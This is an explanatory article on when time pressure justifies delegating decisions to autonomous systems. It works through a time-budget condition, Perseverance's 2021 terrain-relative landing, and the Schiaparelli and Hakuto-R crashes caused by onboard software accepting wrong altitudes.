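# Delegating time-critical decisions to autonomous systems in medicine, space and war

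## When there is no time to ask a person

An autonomous system, once active, selects and carries out actions without further human input for some period. Engineers have built such systems to land spacecraft on Mars, to stop a lethal heart rhythm with a shock from inside the patient's chest, and to fire at incoming missiles. These jobs have little in common except that the time to act would often run out before a person could receive the facts, judge them and send back an answer.

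Delegation means that people decide to let a machine choose the action in a defined class of situations. The machine might choose when to open a parachute or whether to fire. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adapts a definition of autonomous systems from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. The definition includes systems that an operator can override and machines that carry no weapon. In one of Devitt's examples, a commander sends uncrewed underwater vehicles across a stretch of ocean, and they might accidentally damage a protected reef.

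Lack of time is only one reason to delegate. Devitt distinguishes fast systems from swarms, in which too many machines act at once for one person to follow, and from slow systems such as undersea surveillance craft, where so little happens that human attention drifts. A swarm or a slow patrol may be a good candidate for autonomy, but the reason has to be something other than a deadline no person could meet.

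### The time condition

A person can control an event as it unfolds only if

B ≥ D₁ + H + D₂

where

- B is the time budget, the time from the first detectable sign of the event to the last moment at which an action can still change the outcome;
- D₁ is the delay of the incoming data;
- H is the time a person needs to perceive, judge and act;
- D₂ is the delay of the returning command.

Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, and D₁ and D₂ add up to the round-trip latency. The time left for a person is the budget minus the round-trip latency. If the result is negative, no one can help in time, however quick or well trained they are.

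The time available for a decision starts when a sensor detects the threat and ends before the harm occurs. A missile battery, for example, has to fire early enough for its interceptor to reach the target, so the interceptor's flight time reduces the time left to decide. A better sensor can add time by detecting the threat earlier.

### How long a person takes

H varies widely. It is shortest for a simple reaction, in which a person waits for one known signal and gives one known response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults pressed a mouse button whenever a bullseye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delay of the monitor and mouse. These people had practised, expected the next bullseye within two seconds, and had nothing to decide, so about a fifth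 of a second is a floor for H.

Drivers who must take back control from an automated car have to notice the warning, understand the road, choose a response, get their hands and feet into position, and then steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were about a second slower the first time than the second, and holding a phone or similar device added about 1.3 seconds.

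Those figures may overstate or understate the time drivers need. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people who have time tend to use it, so it does not measure how fast they could have responded in a hurry. Timing in these studies also stops at the first steering, braking or button press, which may come before the driver has understood much. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators.

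People take even longer to respond to an unfamiliar emergency. In January 2009 an Airbus A320, US Airways Flight 1549, struck a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River a little over three minutes after it had reached its highest point. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (2025), used simulators to test whether the pilots could have glided to a runway. In 15 usable runs, fully briefed test pilots turned for an airport at once, and eight of the runs ended in a safe landing. The investigators then flew one run with a 35-second delay to allow time for recognising how much thrust had gone and deciding what to do, and that run failed.

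One run is weak evidence about whether the plane could have reached the runway. The 35 seconds are more useful because they are the investigators' estimate of H for experienced professionals in a situation that none of them expected. This estimate is more than 150 times the simple reaction time. The crew had a checklist for the loss of both engines, but Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, and the pilots never got past the first of its three parts.

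Devitt accepts that soldiers and pilots can train themselves to respond faster, including to ethical decisions, but holds that slow, reflective reasoning does not speed up in the same way. (Devitt acknowledges that psychologists dispute a sharp division between fast and slow thinking.) The right value of H therefore depends on what the decision demands. If somebody only has to press a button, H may be under a second. If they have to weigh whether an object on a screen is a hostile missile or a friendly aircraft, H should include the time needed for that judgement.

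### A planet, a moon and a missile

The table applies the condition to three cases. NASA published the Mars figures before the rover Perseverance landed in February 2021. The other two rows use round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Case | Time budget | Round-trip latency | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing, from entry to touchdown | 7 min | 22 min 44 s | Nothing: 15 min 44 s short |
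| Moon landing, hazard seen 10 s before touchdown | 10 s | 2.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Missile detected 20 km away at 1,000 m/s | 20 s at most | Close to zero | Under 20 s |

A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. The descent takes about seven minutes and a signal takes 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, so news that the spacecraft has entered the atmosphere arrives more than four minutes after touchdown, when the rover is "already on the ground", according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. NASA gives the one-way time for commands as 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Even at 3 minutes the round trip takes six, and the parachute opens about four minutes after entry, so a reply would come too late. Later choices, such as where to set down once the cameras have matched the terrain, must be made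 within seconds.

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radio signal takes roughly 2.6 seconds to travel there and back. A person on Earth can therefore make some decisions in time but not others. If a response is needed within ten seconds, a controller has 7.4 seconds to look and respond, which is ample for a prepared reaction but far too short for a judgement that takes 35 seconds. If a hazard appears four seconds before touchdown, the controller has only 1.4 seconds.

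Apollo 11 shows that people on the ground can still give useful advice over such a link. During the descent on 20 July 1969, the guidance computer raised a "1202" alarm, a sign of overload, and Neil Armstrong asked Houston for a reading on it. Houston replied "We're GO on that alarm", according to the transcript at Spacelog, an online archive of space missions. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Apollo 11 Moon landing* adds that Mission Control did not at first seem to register the urgency and answered Armstrong's previous question instead. A lag of this size makes such mix-ups easy. The crew were flying the craft with no radio delay, and the ground could still advise them in time because the landing did not depend on the next two seconds.

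A missile 20 km away that travels at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. The operators sit close to the radar, so latency hardly matters and the difficulty lies in H. If the interceptor has to launch while the missile is still 10 km away, the operators have ten seconds to decide. That is enough time to press a button, and perhaps for an alert operator to check one or two facts on a display, but it is less than a third of what the investigators allowed the pilots over New York. A hypersonic weapon, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, would cover the same 20 km in under 12 seconds. If the radar detected the slower missile at 100 km, the operators would have 90 seconds before the interceptor had to launch, which seems long enough for a human to decide.

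### Distance, speed and the lost link

It may be impossible to ask a person in time because they are too far away, the event is too fast, or the communication link has failed. These causes have different remedies, and delegating the decision is easier to defend where no other remedy exists.

Distance increases latency, and because radio signals can't travel faster than light, the only way to reduce that delay is to put people nearer, as Apollo did by sending a crew. Speed reduces the time available for a decision but doesn't change latency. In a fast event, whether there is time to ask a person depends partly on the equipment. Designers can often provide earlier warning, a longer-range sensor, or a display that brings the relevant facts together and so reduces H, the time a person needs to decide.

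When a drone's radio link is lost or jammed (drowned in noise), the drone may have plenty of time but no way to contact its operator. It can circle over a target for twenty minutes while the operator, who would need only one, cannot reach it. This still counts as having no time to ask, because there is no upper limit on how long a command could take to arrive. An enemy can cause the loss deliberately. The link may also come back at any moment, so waiting or flying home is a serious option for the drone, as it never is for a spacecraft falling towards Mars.

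The reasons a person can't be consulted in time can also overlap. NASA expected the direct signals from Perseverance to end about a minute before touchdown, because the landing site would have no line of sight to Earth, and arranged for an orbiter to relay data with an added lag of about 16 seconds. The engineers were already too far away to control the landing, so losing the direct signal could only have kept them from knowing what had happened.

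### From a shortage of time to a case for delegation

People who defend handing over a time-critical decision usually rely on an argument of this shape:

1. The decision cannot wait.
2. No person can make it in time.
3. The machine's errors are tolerable.
4. Leaving the decision unmade is worse.

If all four conditions hold, people have good reason to let the machine decide. The time condition shows only that no person can decide in time. It takes the time available as given, so it cannot show that the deadline is real, and it does not account for how often the machine is wrong or what happens if nobody acts.

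Whether a decision can wait depends on the situation. An aircraft without engine power will come down whatever the crew does, so the crew faces a physical deadline. If a target will still be there tomorrow, an operator who wants to strike it today has a preference about timing, perhaps a strong one, but no physical deadline.

Whether a system's errors are tolerable depends as much on the stakes as on the error rate. A rover that misjudges a slope can destroy equipment and years of work, while an air-defence battery that misidentifies an aircraft can kill its crew. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on defence against hypersonic weapons, Cowen and Williams (2021) worry about "brittle" automation, which works well up to some threshold and then fails suddenly without warning. They want systems that degrade gradually and let the operator see it happening.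 This helps less in a very fast event, because a person who has no time to make the decision also has no time to correct it.

Whether a decision can safely be left unmade depends largely on the default action, which is what the system does when its data are missing, contradictory or outside the conditions its designers planned for. Flight 1549 is a human example of a good fallback. The river was a bad place to land, but the NTSB concluded, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, that ditching there was better than trying for an airport, and everyone aboard survived. A lander in the Martian atmosphere has no comparable fallback. It crashes if it does nothing, so even a fairly unreliable machine improves on inaction. A drone that has lost contact can often turn back, though it then misses its target, so the machine must be much more reliable to improve on that default.

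### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe degrees of delegation by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. Usage varies, and Cowen and Williams apply "on the loop" to a user who controls only the planning of what the automation will do. Under the definitions above, that user would be out of the loop once the action starts.

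Approval or a veto gives a person real control only if it fits within the time budget. An operator who sees a battery select its target two seconds before launch has enough time to hit a stop button but far too little to find out whether the target is friendly. The organisation chart may place that operator on the loop, but for this decision the operator is out of it. Asking for consent each time does not fully solve the problem either, since people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. Cowen and Williams still prefer consent to a veto because it keeps the operator engaged, but they make an exception where almost no time remains. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Devitt reports, takes a stricter line on autonomous weapons and calls for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.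 Nobody can meet that demand during the event if the budget is shorter than H.

An accountability gap arises when a system causes harm and no person or body can fairly answer for it; philosophers call the moral part a "responsibility gap". Lack of time helps create such gaps. Devitt uses an account of moral responsibility in which people are to blame only if they were free to decide, knew enough, were capable of deciding and could reasonably foresee the result. An operator with half a second to decide fails at least the capability condition. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that software agents built on language models are not formally accountable under existing law, and argues that a supervising human makes responsibility easier to assign. But blaming a supervisor who had no real chance to step in may still be unfair. Devitt looks instead to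 the people who decided, before deployment and with time to think, what the machine was allowed to do.

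## Perseverance's landing on Mars in 2021

On 18 February 2021 a capsule carrying NASA's rover Perseverance entered the Martian atmosphere at more than 5 km a second. Seven minutes later the rover was on the floor of Jezero Crater. As in earlier Mars landings, the signal delay meant that nobody on Earth could help at any point in the descent. But this was the first Mars landing in which the spacecraft chose its landing spot on the way down, from those that people had marked as safe before launch.

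NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which built the rover, calls this capability Terrain Relative Navigation. It has two parts. The Lander Vision System works out where the spacecraft is by comparing photographs of the ground with a stored map, and Safe Target Selection then picks the landing point. Much of the rest of the landing system came from Curiosity, a rover that landed in 2012 with no means of recognising the ground beneath it.

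### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues reconstructed the flight from the sensor records in *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction*. The table shows their figures converted to time since entry and height above the landing site. Speeds are relative to the air, except at touchdown. The image-matching row is an estimate based on the planned starting height and the rate of fall.

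| Event | Time after entry | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 131 km | 5,334 m/s |
| Steering begins | 51 s | 61 km | 5,381 m/s |
| First steering reversal | 1 min 22 s | 28 km | 4,286 m/s |
| Parachute opens | 4 min 1 s | 12.6 km | 414 m/s |
| Heat shield drops away | 4 min 23 s | 10.5 km | 146 m/s |
| Image matching begins | About 5 min 35 s | About 4 km | About 85 m/s |
| Parachute and backshell released | 5 min 58 s | 2.2 km | 82 m/s |
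| Touchdown | 6 min 59 s | 0 | 0.8 m/s |

The guidance software first had to decide how to steer. The capsule's centre of gravity was to one side of its axis, which gave it a little lift, and the software rolled the capsule to point that lift in the direction needed. It switched the lift from one side to the other three times. Steering began early because the air high up was as much as 150% denser than the engineers had predicted. Below 40 km, the density was within 12% of the prediction.

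The parachute opened four minutes after entry. Curiosity's software had timed this step by speed, but JPL's *Zeroing in on the Target* explains that Perseverance used a range trigger, which goes by the distance left to the target. This lets a capsule open its parachute earlier if it is flying too far, or later if it is falling short. The trigger shrank the landing ellipse, the oval in which engineers expect a spacecraft to land, to 7.7 by 6.6 km. In Zierler's interview *Andrew Johnson* (2023), Johnson, who led the work on the vision system, puts the ellipse at about 15 km for Curiosity and 100 km for the two rovers that landed in 2004.

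The spacecraft could not steer for nearly two minutes after its parachute opened. During that time it drifted with the local wind, according to *Pre- and Post-entry, Descent and Landing Assessment of the Martian Atmosphere* (Mischna, Villar and colleagues, 2022). The heat shield fell away 23 seconds after the parachute opened, and a radar then began to measure the distance to the ground and the speed of approach. The vision system started at a height of about 4 km, when the spacecraft had some 20 seconds left under the parachute to determine where the wind had carried it and choose a landing point.

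At an altitude of 2.2 km, the spacecraft released the parachute and the backshell, the upper part of the capsule. A rocket-powered descent stage then had 61 seconds to fly to the chosen point, lower the rover on cables and set it down on its wheels.

### Matching photographs to a map

Until the camera started, the spacecraft estimated its position only by dead reckoning. An inertial measurement unit recorded acceleration and rotation, and the computer added these up from a starting position that navigators on Earth had supplied, so small errors accumulated. The vision system had to remove an initial position error of up to 3.2 km (Johnson, 2021, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*). An error that large would make a hazard map useless, because the spacecraft could be above a cliff while its computer placed it over a plain.

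The team made the reference map from orbital photographs in which one pixel covers about 30 cm of ground. They reduced these to a coarse map at 12 m per pixel and a fine one at 6 m. The system treats any patch with a distinctive pattern of light and dark as a landmark, whether or not it is a crater or hill that a person would recognise.

1. The camera photographs the ground about once a second. From 4 km up, its 90-degree lens takes in roughly 8 km of terrain, at about 8 m per pixel.
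2. The computer uses the spacecraft's height and tilt to redraw the picture as it would look from directly above, at the scale of the map.
3. In coarse matching, the computer selects five patches, each about 1.5 km across, and compares each one with every position in a stretch of map some 12 km wide. The position where the light and dark pixels agree best is the candidate match. After three pictures it has 15 landmarks, and it calculates the spacecraft position that fits them best.
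4. In fine matching, the computer searches only about 600 m of map for each patch, because the error of kilometres has gone. It can therefore use many more and much smaller patches, up to 150 in each picture. JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019) gives 20 as the minimum for an update.
5. The computer combines each set of matches with the inertial data to update its estimate of position, velocity and tilt.

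The last step is necessary because the spacecraft falls about 85 m between one picture and the next. The inertial unit takes 200 readings a second and fills the gap. To merge the two kinds of data the system uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighting a prediction and a measurement by how uncertain each of them is. In one dimension the rule is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

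where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose that dead reckoning is typically off by 100 m and the image match by 20 m. Then K is 10,000 / 10,400, or 0.96, and the estimate moves almost all the way to the position that the images give. After several good matches P has become small, and a single odd measurement can no longer shift the estimate far. The filter on the spacecraft did this for position, velocity and tilt together.

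A false match is more dangerous than a missing one because it can produce a wrong position with high confidence. The designers had learned this from a smaller system, software Johnson built for the 2004 landings. It estimated sideways speed from three photographs, and the computer of the time could track only four features in total. On each of the two landings, the software rejected one of the four as unreliable. Johnson told Zierler that the method would have failed if it had rejected one more. He concluded that a successor needed about 100 features so that it could reject many and still have enough, and JPL built a dedicated computer to handle them.

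The system also had an operating envelope, a set of conditions fixed beforehand within which it could act by itself. Johnson lists the limits for image matching. The camera had to point within 45 degrees of straight down, and the spacecraft had to be falling at between 60 and 115 m/s and drifting sideways at less than 70 m/s. The ground had to slope by less than 15 degrees and vary enough in brightness. The sun had to be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, because shadows that fall differently from those on the map spoil the match. People could ensure most of these conditions years ahead by choosing the landing site and arrival time. Within the envelope, the design called for the system to find its position to within 40 m in no more than 10 seconds.

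None of this relied on machine learning. In 2023 Johnson knew of no planetary mission that had used it on board. One reason was that spacecraft processors ran at about a tenth of the speed of a laptop. He also preferred methods that engineers had used for years, because the system had to work the first time.

### Picking the landing point

The vision system located the spacecraft but did not look for rocks or cliffs. All the information about hazards came from a second map, made by people on Earth. The mission mapped the hazards on a terrain model and a mosaic of orbital photographs supplied by the US Geological Survey, according to USGS's *High Resolution Imaging Science Experiment Orthorectified Image Mosaic*. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that some hazards were visible in the orbital images and that the team inferred others.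 The team had to infer some hazards because a rock too small to show up in a 30 cm pixel can still damage a lander.

From this map the team derived a list of safe targets, which the spacecraft carried in its memory. Safe Target Selection had to solve a small optimisation problem:

chosen target = the safest point in S ∩ R

The software chose from points that people had marked as safe and that the descent stage could reach from its estimated position with the fuel it had. It passed the chosen point to the guidance system inherited from Curiosity, which flew there, as Dutta, Way and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*. Before the flight, JPL said that the system could move the landing point by up to 600 m.

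The spacecraft could therefore reach only a small part of the landing ellipse, and which part depended on the wind. The team had expected it to land near the middle, on flat ground. The wind pushed it southeast instead, Johnson said in Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*. The safest point it could reach was well away from the intended target, with large, sharp boulders nearby. The engineers had prepared for such drift by mapping hazards over an area of 20 by 20 km.

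Perseverance could avoid only the dangers already on its map. If a rock had been missing from the map, the spacecraft could have landed on it even with a perfect position estimate. JPL called the system "a Neil Armstrong for Mars", but Armstrong, unlike Perseverance, could respond to dangers that the planners had not expected. During the Apollo 11 landing, he saw a boulder field, judged it dangerous, took over from the computer and flew past it.

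### Five metres from the target

The rover touched down 5 m from the point the software had selected, within the required 60 m. In *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021) divided the 60 m among errors in choosing and locating the target, errors that build up between the last match and touchdown, and errors in following the planned path. Shortly before landing, their best estimate of the total error was 33 m. Afterwards they calculated from flight data that it was 8.53 m or less. The 5 m figure comes from later photographs from Mars.

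These numbers give the combined error of every step from photograph to touchdown. The position estimate alone was probably also accurate to within a few metres, far inside its 40 m limit. JPL reasons that the total error could hardly have been so small unless each part was small. That is likely, although two larger errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Karlgaard and colleagues, who used 42 position fixes from the image matching in their reconstruction, also report that the matching was probably far more accurate than required.

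The landing is weaker evidence of the system's safety than of its accuracy. In 2019 Allen Chen, who led the landing team, estimated that the chance of landing successfully at a good spot in Jezero was about 85% without Terrain Relative Navigation and around 99% with it. Success was likely either way, so a single success barely helps to confirm the higher figure. The 5 m result shows that the system steered precisely to a chosen point, which a lander drifting down on its parachute would have matched only by luck.

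### Landing without a match

If the vision system had produced no usable position, the spacecraft could have tried the match again or switched to another computer. If that failed, the default was to try to land without terrain matching, as Curiosity had done. The new software supplied a position and a target, but the older guidance, radar and rockets could complete a landing without them. Johnson describes a simple interface that "does no harm" to the system inherited from Curiosity.

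Based on Chen's 85% figure, a failed match would have raised the estimated risk of a bad landing from about 1% to about 15%, which is serious for a mission of this size but far better than doing nothing. This default also made it easier for JPL to add an untried system to a proven one, because most failures would leave the mission no worse off than it would have been without the new system.

The exception is a wrong position that passes every check. The older guidance would then fly accurately to the wrong place, perhaps from safe ground to a hazard, and the fallback would never be used. Protection against this had to come from the large number of landmarks, the rejection of bad matches and the testing. Tobin (2021) reports in *CMU Robotics Alumnus Leads Development of Critical Landing Technology* that, after touchdown, the team learned from a short message, "LVS Valid", that the system had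 accepted its own solution.

JPL did not expect to have such a fallback on a planned lander that would collect Perseverance's rock samples. The lander would have to set down within 60 m of a spot chosen on Earth. Johnson, who was working on it in 2023, told Zierler that it could not land without its vision system and that the system would have to work every time.

### Testing a landing that nobody could rehearse

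Engineers cannot test a complete Mars landing on Earth, because the gravity and air are different and the sequence starts at more than 5 km a second. Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018) note in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* that simulation is the only way to represent the whole sequence short of flying it, and that NASA's Mars programme required more than one simulation. NASA's Langley Research Center produced the official predictions with a program called POST2, and JPL used its own program, DSENDS, as an independent check. The engineers ran many simulated landings with randomly varied conditions, and also pushed the system beyond the conditions they expected to see where it failed.

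Independent programs can still share a false assumption. Johnson recalled that while preparing the 2004 landings, engineers realised their models had left out a steady wind that could push the parachute sideways, and they had to add his camera system late in the project. For Perseverance, a group of atmospheric scientists spent seven years studying the weather at the candidate sites. Mischna and colleagues explain that the group used two regional weather models because there were too few surface measurements to tell which was more accurate. The group also fed simulated dust storms into the landing simulations, and outside reviewers checked twice whether it had covered the full range of plausible conditions.

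Simulated photographs might also differ from real ones in ways that affected the matching, so the team tested the vision system outdoors. Early helicopter flights showed that it could find its position over varied terrain, but a helicopter does not descend like a Mars lander. In 2014 the team mounted the system on Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically, and flew it twice in the Mojave Desert. The system found its position during the descent, and the rocket changed course to a safe site. According to JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021), those flights secured the technology's place on the mission.

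The largest field test followed in April and May 2019. Over three weeks, a helicopter carried an engineering model of the system on 17 flights above dunes, lava and dry valleys in California. The crew repeated the spacecraft's descent profile, and JPL counted the equivalent of 659 Mars landings. These runs tested the matching on real ground in real sunlight, but not the parachute, the rockets or the handover between them. JPL's announcement does not include the number of failed runs, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Chen's 99% was a judgement based on both tests and simulations, and he noted that only about 40% of all missions sent to Mars had landed successfully.

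There was still a strong case for trusting the system, mainly because each kind of test covered a weakness of another. Engineers used the field flights to check whether the simulated images were realistic, and the simulations covered speeds and heights that no helicopter could reach. Laboratory tests of the flight hardware covered vacuum, vibration and temperature. After the landing, *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) compared the POST2 predictions with the flight data to identify which models to improve for later missions.

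### What people decided and what the machine decided

People made nearly all the decisions that called for judgement, and they had time to think about them. They chose Jezero from the candidate sites, drew the hazard map and decided which patches of ground counted as safe. They also decided how much fuel the descent stage would carry and set the limits of 40 m and 60 m. They could still adjust some flight settings in the last weeks, and the final weather forecast came only hours before landing.

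During the descent, the spacecraft determined its position and chose a landing point from a list. Both results depended on the wind, which nobody could know in advance. The position was a measurement that engineers could later check. To choose the landing point, the spacecraft applied a rule that people had written to a list that people had approved. It could not accept the risk of a rougher spot in order to reach more interesting rocks.

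The first two of the four conditions for delegation clearly hold, since the capsule was falling and Earth was too far away. Tests gave good reason to think the errors tolerable. The last condition, that leaving the decision unmade would be worse, clearly holds for the landing as a whole. The choice of landing point is different, because Curiosity had landed without choosing one during its descent, by going to flatter ground. Perseverance had to choose because scientists wanted samples from an ancient river delta at Jezero, a site the mission had originally considered too hazardous. If the mission went there, a machine had to pick the spot because people could not do so in time. But people chose to go to Jezero and decided how much risk the science was worth, and no lives were at stake.

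Once the rover had landed, decisions no longer had to be made within a deadline, and people took back much of the control. They send Perseverance a plan each day. The rover finds its own way around rocks, using the same computer that guided the landing, but if it cannot carry out an instruction, it stops and waits for people on Earth to decide what to do. Johnson told Zierler that the scientists strongly prefer to keep tight control over where the rover goes and what it measures.

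## Landers lost after a wrong onboard decision

Perseverance had a fallback if it could not find its position, but none if its software accepted a wrong one. Two other landers crashed because their computers accepted a wrong altitude. In 2016, the computer on Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, calculated that the craft was below the surface of Mars when it was almost 4 km above it. In 2023, the computer on Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander from the Japanese company ispace, calculated that the craft had reached the ground when it was still about 5 km up. The altimeters on both landers were working.

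### Schiaparelli and the height below ground

Schiaparelli entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 to test a landing for ESA before a larger mission planned for 2020. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the official inquiry, gives the times used to calculate the table. The first two heights come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

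| Event | Time after the craft detected the atmosphere |
|---|---|
| Parachute opens, 12 km up | 3 min 1 s |
| Heat shield drops away, 7.8 km up | 3 min 41 s |
| Radar starts | 3 min 57 s |
| Software begins to use the radar data despite a failed check | 4 min 24 s |
| Parachute and backshell come away | 4 min 27 s |
| Thrusters start | 4 min 29 s |
| Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km up | 4 min 32 s |
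| Impact | 5 min 6 s |
| Planned touchdown | 5 min 43 s |

The trouble began as the parachute filled and the capsule swung beneath it about two and a half times a second. This was fast enough to saturate the inertial measurement unit, meaning that the rotation rate had reached or exceeded the highest value it could measure. The unit set a flag to signal this. While the flag was set, the guidance software estimated the capsule's orientation by adding up rotation at that maximum rate, even though the capsule was actually swinging back and forth.

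The error in the estimate depended on how long the flag stayed set. The project team believed that it lasted 15 milliseconds. If the limit were 150 degrees a second, for example, that would add an error of about 2 degrees, while a flag lasting a full second could add up to 150 degrees. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the capsule was almost upside down, with its heat shield towards the sky. By then the swinging had mostly died away and the capsule was hanging normally under its parachute.

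The software used this angle to convert the radar's distance reading into a height:

height = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

For a capsule that hangs straight down, the cosine is 1 and the height equals the distance. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so if the ground was 4 km away, the formula put the capsule 3.9 km below the surface.

An onboard check detected a contradiction between the radar and inertial data, and the check kept failing for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that a faulty radar would be the cause of any such contradiction. But Schiaparelli could not land without its radar, so they had programmed the software to combine the two sets of data anyway once a time limit passed. The software had no check to rule out a height below ground.

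The software released the parachute because the calculated height was below the limit for doing so. It then had to decide when to stop the thrusters, and for this it used an estimate of the craft's energy. Per kilogram, that is

energy = g × height + ½ × speed²

where g is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 m/s² on Mars. The thrusters were to stop when the energy fell below a set threshold, as it should just above the ground. With a height of −3,900 m the first term is about −14,400 joules. Even a speed of 100 m/s adds only 5,000, so the condition for stopping was true at once. The thrusters fired for three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. Schiaparelli then fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 m/s, or 540 km/h. The plan had been to stop the thrusters 1.8 m above the surface and drop the lander onto a crushable base, according to Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues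 (2022), in *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design*.

The lander crashed about two minutes after its parachute opened, so even with Mars at its closest, the first sign of the problem could not have reached Earth before then.

### A sensor that worked and a test that nobody ran

The inquiry board first checked whether the inertial unit had failed. Laboratory tests showed that the unit worked normally under violent motion, and a separate calculation from the capsule's accelerometers gave much the same rotation, so the capsule really had swung that fast. The board concluded that the engineers should have expected such rapid rotation, because NASA's earlier flights and wind-tunnel tests had shown similar behaviour. When the Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's parachute opening with its own, more detailed model, the rotation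 exceeded the sensor's range in many of the runs.

The project's model left out how a parachute's area pulses when it opens at about twice the speed of sound. This omission mattered a great deal because the project had only one simulator that could check the whole descent, whereas NASA had required more than one for Perseverance. Tolker-Nielsen says a mistake in any part of a single simulator "can ruin everything". Running the simulator thousands of times with varied conditions does not help if every run contains the same mistake.

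The engineers had a warning when one of the project's simulated descents produced a rotation above 150 degrees a second, but they did not study the worst combination of conditions around that case. They also never tested how the delivered sensor behaved when saturated. On the test bench, they used the inertial unit only to check its wiring and the direction of its signals. In the simulations, they replaced it with a mathematical model written by the prime contractor, not by the company that made the sensor.

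The software followed its specification, including a mistake that gave the wrong sign to the rotation during saturation. Tests after the crash showed that the wrong sign made no difference, since an error of that size is fatal in either direction.

The board judged that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and the other weaknesses would probably have remained hidden. This is a reason for caution about any single successful landing, including Perseverance's. The board also thought that a landing might still have been possible after the sensor saturated. The radar could have helped determine the capsule's tilt, and its echoes from the ground showed that the capsule was not upside down.

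### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Hakuto-R Mission 1 began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023 and was due to land at about 01:43. The operator, ispace (2023), reports that the flight went as expected until the scheduled landing time. By then the lander had finished braking and was upright, descending at less than 1 m/s, but it was still about 5 km above the surface.

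On the way, the lander had crossed the rim of a crater, which Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies as Atlas, the crater where it was supposed to land. The ground dropped by about 3 km, and the laser rangefinder correctly reported a sudden increase in height. The reading differed from the expected height by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

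The designers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor broke. Its rule was roughly

accept a reading only if |measured height − expected height| ≤ limit

The weakness is that the software needs new readings to correct its own height estimate. Suppose it rejects any reading more than 1 km from that estimate. If it estimates 10 km and the rangefinder measures 13 km, it rejects the reading. A little later, its estimate is 9 km, the rangefinder measures 12 km, and it rejects that reading too. The difference stays at 3 km, so one real jump in the terrain can make the software ignore a working sensor for the rest of the flight. Perseverance's software had enough landmarks to work despite such rejections. Hakuto-R apparently had no other way to correct its height estimate once it had discarded its rangefinder's readings.

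A 3 km drop accounts for only part of a 5 km error, and ispace does not explain the other 2 km. Some of that may be drift, which builds up in an uncorrected estimate, as it does in dead reckoning.

The lander was nearly hovering in the last phase of its flight. At 1 m/s, it would have needed 83 minutes to descend 5 km, and it ran out of fuel first. It then probably fell freely. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 m/s.

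A decision on the ground to change the landing site helped cause the crash. The change came after the mission had passed its critical design review, at which engineers approve the detailed design, in February 2021, and it altered the terrain the lander would cross. The filter might have worked well over a plain, but ispace's many landing simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route.

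Both teams had assumed that a disagreement between the distance sensor and the software's own estimate would indicate a faulty sensor. Schiaparelli's software was instructed to use its radar anyway, while Hakuto-R's was instructed to discard its rangefinder's readings. Both instructions led to a crash, so the remedy can't be simply to trust the sensor more or to trust it less. The software needed a way to tell whether the sensor or the estimate was wrong, and neither team had tested its software in a case where the estimate was wrong and the sensor was right.

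### Why a Moon lander still decides for itself

No one on Earth could have saved Schiaparelli, but it is less clear that no one could have saved Hakuto-R. The round-trip signal delay was only about 2.6 seconds, and the team stayed in contact with the lander until the very end of the landing, as Scientific American reported.

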